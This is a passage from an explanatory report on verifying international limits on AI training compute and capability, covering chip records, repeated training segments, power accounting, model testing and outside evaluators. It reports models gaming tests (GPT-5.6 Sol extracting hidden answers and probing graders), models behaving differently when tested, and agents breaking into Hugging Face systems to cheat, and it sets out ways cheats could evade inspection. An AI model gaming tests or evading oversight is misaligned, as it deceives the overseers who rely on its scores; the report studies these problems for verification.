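A fingerprint keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from swapping them for others later. If the developer trained a secret model on those chips, it can't explain the fingerprints with the record of a different run. The developer could try to invent a record that leads to the same weights, so the inspector repeats some of the training.

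The inspector works on a small cluster that both sides trust, so the developer's data and weights never leave protected computers. Once the record has passed these tests, the inspector can calculate the training compute from it and compare the figure with a legal limit. The scheme also needs a registry of chips, because an inspector can't read the log of a chip nobody has declared.

### How many segments to repeat

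If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, one random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* checks find at least one false segment is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of the segments are false, an inspector who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, because the chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

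Shavit applies a formula of this kind to the chips themselves, where *f* is the share of chips used in a secret run and *k* is the number of chips inspected. Suppose the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents were all H100s that kept such logs. If 32,000 of them were used for a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 1,900 chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those used. For a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 320 chips, they would have to examine about 190,000.

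The computation needed to repeat a segment depends on how often the developer saves the weights. If a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has a checkpoint every 13 minutes, it has about 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or almost three months on 1,000 H100s. With a checkpoint every 78 seconds, repeating 300 segments would take about nine days on the same hardware. But each checkpoint of a model with 500 billion weights is at least a terabyte, so the developer would have to store at least 100,000 terabytes instead of 10,000.

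Random sampling will probably miss a single false segment in a record. A cheat could join the first half of one real run to the second half of another, so that every segment is correct except the one at the join. An inspector who checked 300 of 10,000 segments at random would have only a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment. One test measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since a join should cause a sudden jump.

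### Why an honest calculation may not match exactly

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

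AI chips do this kind of addition constantly, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Different models of chip also divide the work differently. Each training step then starts from slightly different weights than in the other run, so the differences can grow.

An inspector who demanded identical weights would accuse honest developers. The fingerprint can still confirm that the developer has handed over the exact checkpoint from the chip, because that involves no new training. For the repeated segment, the inspector instead accepts any result within a tolerance ε:

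distance between repeated and reported weights ≤ ε

To choose ε, the inspector could repeat an honest segment several times and measure how much the results differ. Suppose the weights normally move 100 units during a segment, and repeated runs end up within 1 unit of one another. Setting ε to 2 would let honest developers pass and catch a developer that had skipped the training or used very different data. It might not catch one that had added a few unreported examples. Shorter segments help because they leave less time for errors to build up.

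Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Differences between types of chip are harder to deal with, so the inspector may need the same type of chip that the developer used. They identify six causes of variation in inference and a fairly simple way to remove each one. An inspector checking a model's answers could therefore require an exact match.

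### Records invented to pass the test

A determined cheat that had secretly trained a forbidden model would work backwards from it, searching for innocent-looking data and starting weights that seem to produce the same model.

Baker and colleagues suggest defences based on 2023 experiments by Choi and others. The rules could require the starting weights and the order of the data to be random in a way the developer can't control. This would defeat any fake that depends on training the model on chosen examples in a particular order. The inspector can also test each checkpoint on the data recorded just before it, because models tend to memorise their most recent training data best.

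Reinforcement learning weakens these defences. The model generates its own examples during training, so nobody can shuffle them in advance. The inspector would have to check how the developer generated them.

The code can also be dishonest. A program might appear to train a model while actually copying in finished weights hidden in the data. If the inspector ran that program again, it would produce exactly the reported result. Baker and colleagues propose forcing the code into the standard form of training:

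new weights = old weights + *u*(gradients so far)

The gradient gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and *u* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The inspector could limit *u* to a short program, say under 10,000 characters, and calculate the gradients with separate software. A cheat would then have to hide the finished weights in the code that defines the model and its error, so the inspector could concentrate the search there.

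These tests have had only limited trials, and someone may find a way around them. Inspectors could discourage this by keeping the records in secure storage and testing them again when methods improve, because a developer that fooled them at first could still be caught years later.

### Measuring the traffic between chips

Shavit's scheme relies on software inside the developer's own chips. An alternative is to attach devices called network taps to the cables between the chips. The taps would copy a random sample of the data the chips exchange during a training run, along with the small programs sent to the chips. The inspector could rerun some of those programs on trusted chips and check whether the traffic fits the declared run.

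The best place for a tap is next to each chip, but the connections there carry around a terabyte per second and are often proprietary or sealed into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and easier to modify, but a tap there would miss whatever the chips inside one server send to each other. Even at the slower speed, the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small part of it.

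Analysing the sample is harder than collecting it. According to Baker and colleagues, showing from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. Encryption can also make the traffic unreadable, unless the developer shares the keys with the computers that do the checking. For now, server-level taps look more useful for supplementing repeated calculations than for replacing them.

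### Chips that certify their own work

Some chips can already prove their identity with a secret key, which is a form of attestation. More ambitiously, a chip could sign a certificate of the work it has done, stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data.

This depends on "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved software. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to each other. An inspector could use it to test a developer's model without receiving a copy.

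The developer might delete any incriminating certificate. The chip could count its certificates with a counter that can only go up, so the inspector would notice if one were missing. Alternatively, the chip could slow down unless it regularly receives confirmation that the inspector has its latest certificates.

In principle this is the most precise method, since it records the computation directly instead of inferring it from cables or power use. The main objection is that existing chips are not secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel also counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Many of these attacks came from people with small budgets, whereas a government that wanted to break a treaty could spend far more and would have the chips in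 its own buildings.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits require new chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspector may also distrust the company that made the chip. Checking for hidden circuits means taking a sample of chips apart and scanning each layer with an electron microscope, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

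### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose that data centres install simple hardware made only for verification, and that the parties set up a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results without revealing anyone's secrets.

Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share such a place. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The inspected party controls the outer room, including every cable and everyone who leaves, and blocks radio signals. Only a short, agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail", gets out.

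Checking is harder if the developer uses chips made in its own country. The inspector needs similar chips to reproduce the results closely, but those chips could contain a hidden function that makes false records pass. The developer could convert its code to run on chips the inspector trusts, but the results would then match less closely. Simulating the developer's chips on trusted ones would avoid both problems, but it would take about 10,000 times as much computation, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

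### Accounting for every chip-hour

Repeating parts of the declared jobs can't reveal a job the developer left out. An inspector can look for one by comparing the declared work with the site's power use, as described earlier, or with the time its chips were running. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector calculates:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable share of peak)

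Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the developer declares jobs totalling 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour at its peak. If no one could achieve more than 40% of that peak, the declared jobs could account for as little as 5.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run of 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than twice the strictest limit in the draft treaties.

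But the developer may have been inefficient. If its chips averaged 31% of their peak, the declared jobs took the whole month and there was no secret run. Baker and colleagues say this share can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers. They suggest that inspectors help honest developers run their jobs more efficiently, which would also save the developers money.

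A cheat could exploit the formula by declaring the same job twice or padding its code with useless operations. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but they may struggle to recognise padding in a complicated program. They can also check power use, since a job that really ran should have left the expected pattern.

The accounts would also have to cover failed experiments, customers' questions and scientific work, not just the large runs that current laws cover. An inspector can check a physics simulation much like a training run, by repeating the calculation between two saved states. The owner could also move such work to ordinary processors. If an AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather forecasts, inspectors would have reason to be suspicious even before repeating any of the calculations.

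These methods leave substantial errors, so they suit a limit on very large runs, where a few per cent of unexplained time doesn't matter much. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chip-hours over 90 days is enough for a run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle be enough to check an agreement. A cheat would have to get past every layer in use.

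| Layer | How it tests a report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign certificates of their work | Current features are probably hackable, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Inspectors compare sampled traffic with the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis, and the best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors and recomputation | Inspectors repeat samples and account for chip-hours | Cheats may invent records, and efficiency is hard to estimate |
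| Whistleblowers | Staff report false declarations | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declarations | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Analyzing traffic samples and repeating calculations both require trusted chips, so a hidden flaw in those chips could undermine two layers at once.

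The last three layers depend on how many people know about a run. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Inspectors could use a supervised computer to show an engineer the part of a declaration that describes the engineer's own work, and ask whether it is correct. If every relevant employee had to attend a session of the same length, the employer couldn't tell who had reported a problem. This will work less well if AI takes over much of the engineering and fewer people know what a cluster is doing.

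### How soon, and at what cost

Harack and colleagues judge that inspectors could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many sites, rapidly improving algorithms and AI used for military secrets. Their forecast is more optimistic than the estimate Ansari cites for mechanisms built into chips, which totals five and a half to eight years.

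Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The two reports are compatible, since five years of serious effort is a demanding condition.

Baker and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, most of the specific problems in that effort were receiving little or no work. The two exceptions they mention are $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that would guard and monitor AI chips, and $2–10 million announced in 2025 for verification and other hardware mechanisms. Even at the top of that range, the total is about a ninth of what a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs at the rental price used earlier.

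Installing the equipment would cost far more than designing it. To keep errors small, inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but leave more room for cheating.

### What engineers have built so far

Several parts of the system exist, mostly because customers wanted them for other reasons. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, designed largely to protect customers' data. Baker and colleagues doubt that these products would withstand an attack by a state, and report that the companies that make such hardware rarely have leading security laboratories test it.

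In the best-known trial, the UK's AI Security Institute used some of these features to run safety tests confidentially. The institute is a government body that tests AI models, and its partners in the pilot were Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Everyone involved was cooperating, so the pilot is evidence that such tests can work in practice, but not that they would catch someone cheating.

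Developers have also released a limited open-source tool that certifies which code and data produced a model. Choi and others tested rerunning training on a small scale, and researchers in the 2026 power experiments described earlier recognised hidden training on a single chip. None of this work tested the whole process, from a fingerprint in a chip's log to a repeated segment of a large run, against a skilled opponent.

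Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes, then having the best available experts attack the devices, perhaps in an international competition or through intelligence agencies, and only then mass-producing them. Testing before mass production makes sense because a flaw found in a prototype costs little to fix, while the same flaw in millions of installed devices might mean replacing them all.

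### From a confirmed run to a tested model

Suppose an inspector confirms that a developer trained a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on the data it declared, with no chip-hours unexplained. The run complied with a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the model could still be dangerous, because compute is a crude proxy for ability. Repeating the whole run would reproduce the model without showing whether it is dangerous.

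An inspector can use the record to identify which model to test. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to pass a safety test could submit a weaker model and hold back the real one. If the inspector has the fingerprint of the weights the confirmed run produced, the developer has to submit exactly those weights.

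## Testing what the model itself can do

An inspector who has the right weights can give the model tasks and see how well it does. This avoids much of the guesswork in the other proxies. Training compute, for example, correlates only indirectly and loosely with ability, but a model that breaks into a practice network during a test has shown that it can do so.

A test shows the minimum a model can do under the conditions tested. A success is hard to dispute, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers described the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool it needed. This is a problem for inspectors, because an agreement would usually require them to confirm that a model can't do something.

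Luck also affects the result. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts has about a one-in-five chance of failing all 30 attempts in a test. Yet someone who ran it 100 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Eight kilograms of plutonium weigh the same in any competent laboratory, but testers of AI models have no comparable unit. Two evaluations from 2026 show how much a model's score depends on the testers' choices.

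In June, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a person would need, so it doesn't tell us how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

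chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 92% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

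| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the upper end of the interval is about five and a half years of full-time work.

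Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for exploiting flaws that may not exist in real work. An inspector worried about hacking might consider the theft of hidden source code the most informative result. How much a model cheats can also depend on how testers word their instructions.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An inspector would be uncomfortable relying on this evidence, since some of it came from the company being inspected.

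### One benchmark, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, abstract computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes it has written, but the model has to choose what to note. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compresses the conversation when it grows too long.

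ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, the model scored higher at its lowest setting than at its highest setting without them. It also cost less to run with the features, at about $19,000 for a score of 99.9%, compared with about $26,000 for 62.7% without them.

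The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily such scores mislead. Many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had taken the test with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, which is why ARC Prize uses it. An inspector who wants to know what Astra can do should use the higher score, because anyone with access to OpenAI's features can get that performance. A treaty that set a limit on test scores would have to name the harness, and change it whenever someone wrote a better one.

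A score of 99.9% also leaves a stronger successor almost no room to score higher. It is weak evidence of how well a model would do at work outside the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity of the real world.

### Why a test can underestimate a model

Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the company preserved the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its point that elicitation can matter.

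Both settings were ordinary features of OpenAI's service, so an inspector could easily have left them off without knowing how much they mattered. A developer knows its model best, but under a treaty that limited models' abilities, it would have a reason not to share good settings. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex. Inspectors would need a right to that kind of help, and they could check whether they were getting it by comparing their scores with the developer's internal scores.

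Missing tools can have a similar effect. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs, the model built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. This distinction makes sense for research, but someone misusing the model would have the tools too.

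Safeguards in a public model can also hide what it can do, since a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will score zero on a test about them. METR therefore asked for more than the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol and received a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning.

Later training is harder to allow for because it changes the model after the test and can greatly improve its abilities. Inspectors could fine-tune a copy on the task that worries them and test the result, but someone may find a better training method the following year. A passing result therefore needs an expiry date, particularly if anyone can download the model's weights.

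A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

Other errors overstate a model's ability. A model will score too high if it saw the questions during training or if it exploits a flaw in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. These errors are usually less serious for an inspector than underestimates, because a false alarm leads to another test, while a missed ability may stay undetected.

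### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit one model for testing and run another. The simplest defence is to compare the digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the weights on the company's servers.

This requires access to the servers. Someone who reaches a model over the internet sees only its answers, and a provider could send the questions to a cheaper or less capable model. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype intended to solve this problem. It works roughly as follows:

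1. The provider publishes a fingerprint that commits it to a particular set of weights.
2. When the model answers a question, the provider's computers also produce a mathematical proof that those weights generated the answer.
3. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes and would cover about 16 million requests. Each proof was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 to 21 seconds.

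That is a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which relies on Anthropic's own report. FlashProve can process about 110 tokens a second on one H100.

The proofs still take 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally, so no provider would want to prove every answer. Proving only one answer in 1,000, picked afterwards by the inspector, would add less than 10% to a provider's chip time. As with repeated training segments, a few hundred checks would probably expose a provider that had used a different model for 1% of its answers.

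FlashProve isn't ready for this yet. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text, and only models that use part of their weights for each token. The proof also covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, while commercial services usually calculate with fractions and add some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version at every token. An inspector who insisted on an exact match would have accused an honest provider every time. A looser check would accept those answers but give less assurance about which model wrote them.

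Even a perfect proof covers only the weights. Astra's fingerprint would presumably have been the same in both of ARC Prize's set-ups, even though it scored 37 percentage points higher in one of them. To know that a service is as safe as the one they tested, inspectors would also have to check the harness, the tools, and any filters that block dangerous requests.

Companies also change the weights for innocent reasons. They often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which gives it a new fingerprint. A third party had done this to the version of Llama that Anthropic used. Inspectors would have to decide how much retesting each change requires. They would still need the chip records and training logs to look for a better model held elsewhere.

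### Who can test the models now

No international inspectorate has access to leading models. The European Commission can demand access under the AI Act, but most outside testing depends on agreements with the companies.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models this way before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American advocacy group, that it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

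In September 2026 leading AI companies went further and promised outside evaluators access to training, testing and deployment similar to an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since named these "embedded evaluators" and other outside assessors:

| Company | Evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices |
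| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests of models and of whether they behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems |
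| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of the company's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Most of these projects concern how models behave and how well the company controls them. To enforce a limit on ability, an inspector would instead need to test the company's strongest model, even if the company does not plan to sell it.

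The terms for outside evaluators vary a great deal. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio has much less access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies such arrangements by arguing that some safety information could help malicious people or competitors.

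The ban on seeing the architecture could limit what an inspector can calculate. If METR did not know the number of weights, for example, it could not calculate training compute from the model's size and would have to use the chip records.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work.

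Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

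Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would deter the informants an inspectorate needs. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

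Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

### What evaluators have found from the inside

The most substantial result so far comes from a separate project, in which METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November, METR reported that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had seen results for unreleased models, which no outsider could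 have tested.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. It concluded that the public version understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to internal data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem but said that publishing the details could help others speed up too.

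OpenAI had more legal control over METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because it could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The White House accord

More outsiders may become involved under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

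SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim for the board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord is voluntary, and its auditors will assess whether a company's controls work as intended, not what its models can do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. After the METR and ARC Prize cases, the lack of a common method looks like a serious gap, because six auditors could produce results that nobody can compare. OpenAI says its embedded evaluations also support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with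 four firms*, so the two arrangements may partly merge.

### Limits on ability or limits on compute

The case for basing an agreement on tests is that they measure what the parties care about. A test would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, while a ranking by training compute probably would not. Tests also capture the effects of better data, distillation and longer reasoning, which a compute limit can miss. Developers could sell a large model if tests showed it was harmless. A compute limit has to be lowered often as methods improve, but a rule against models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not go out of date in the same way.

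The main objection is that testing can't start until the model exists, and by then somebody may have copied the weights and the developer may already be using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The paper argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

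It would help to test the model during training, each time the total compute used doubled. In a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a steady rate, an inspector could test after about 11, 23 and 45 days, and again at the end. The developer would have to pause if a result crossed an agreed threshold. But abilities can jump when post-training begins, so the inspector would need extra tests at that stage, with enough time to elicit the model's best performance.

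More frequent tests don't help if the developer keeps the tester out. A company can withdraw from a voluntary programme, and a government with a secret project would never join one. A compute limit depends less on the developer's cooperation, since chip records, power use and informants can point to a project that its owner hasn't disclosed. Inspectors can also apply the limit to a planned training run, before any dangerous model exists. They could therefore use compute to decide whom to visit and when, and tests to decide what the developer may do next, much as Heim and Koessler propose.

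## How much certainty is enough, and what inspection gives away

Inspectors would use chip counts, power readings, developers' reports and repeated calculations together, because a figure falsified in one set of records may not match the others.

### An invented inspection

The treaty, the state and all the figures in this example are invented. The treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and requires states to report any run above 10<sup>25</sup>. One state declares 500,000 H100-equivalents in a group of linked data centres that can draw 600 MW. For the past 180 days it reports three large training runs:

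| Run | H100-equivalents | Days | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250,000 | 90 | 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| B | 100,000 | 70 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| C | 50,000 | 40 | 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

These runs took 31.5 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one H100-equivalent working for one day. The state says its chips also spent 30 million chip-days answering users' questions and 6 million on experiments and other small jobs. That makes 67.5 million chip-days out of a possible 90 million. Inspectors then go through the accounts line by line:

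| Line | Calculation | Expected | Declared or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry | none missing | none missing |
| Power capacity | 500,000 × 0.92 kW for this mix of chips × 1.3 for cooling and losses | 598 MW | 600 MW |
| Running time | 67.5 million ÷ 90 million chip-days | 75% | 75% in the usage logs |
| Average power | 75% of chips at full power and 25% idling at a fifth of it, so 0.8 × 600 MW | 480 MW | 480 MW |
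| Compute for the three runs | 31.5 million chip-days × 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, at 40% of peak speed | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

These figures are consistent. If the registry instead listed all the chips as H100s, which need about 1.5 kW each, the state would need 975 MW to run them all. Inspectors would then ask whether it had a second power supply or kept more than a third of the chips somewhere else.

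A different average on the power meters would also raise questions. If the meters averaged 540 MW, about 62,500 chips that the state called idle could have been working the whole time and performed 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 39 times the reporting threshold. If they averaged 420 MW, the same number of chips might have left the building, and the state might have invented work to hide their absence. There could also be innocent explanations, such as a hot summer, which raises the power needed for cooling.

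Inspectors therefore must allow a margin of error. If they can predict average power to within 5%, a difference of 24 MW could be prediction error, and 25,000 chips could perform 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within that margin. Inspectors could still enforce the ban, because a secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need 29 million chip-days, more than all the idle time the state reported. But a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would raise average power by only 1.5 MW, so they could not use this measurement to enforce the reporting rule.

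Several violations would leave every line in agreement:

- Run B started from the weights that run A produced. The two were really one run of 1.02 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which the treaty bans.
- Run A's chips reached 52% of their peak speed instead of 40%. That alone would put the run over the limit, with the same chips, the same dates and possibly the same power use.
- A tenth of the work reported as answering users' questions was training. It would amount to an unreported run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
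- The state trained another model on chips it had never declared, or rented chips abroad that appear in another country's accounts.
- All three runs were legal, but better methods made one of the models more dangerous than the treaty's authors thought possible at that size.

Inspectors who could repeat parts of the training would have a good chance of catching the false accounts of runs A and B. To check the work of answering users' questions, they would need records of that work or very detailed power readings. The state could settle many of these doubts by opening its records and buildings completely, but few governments would agree to that.

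### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in the early 1960s, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

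Both sides had changed their figures before. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections after the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

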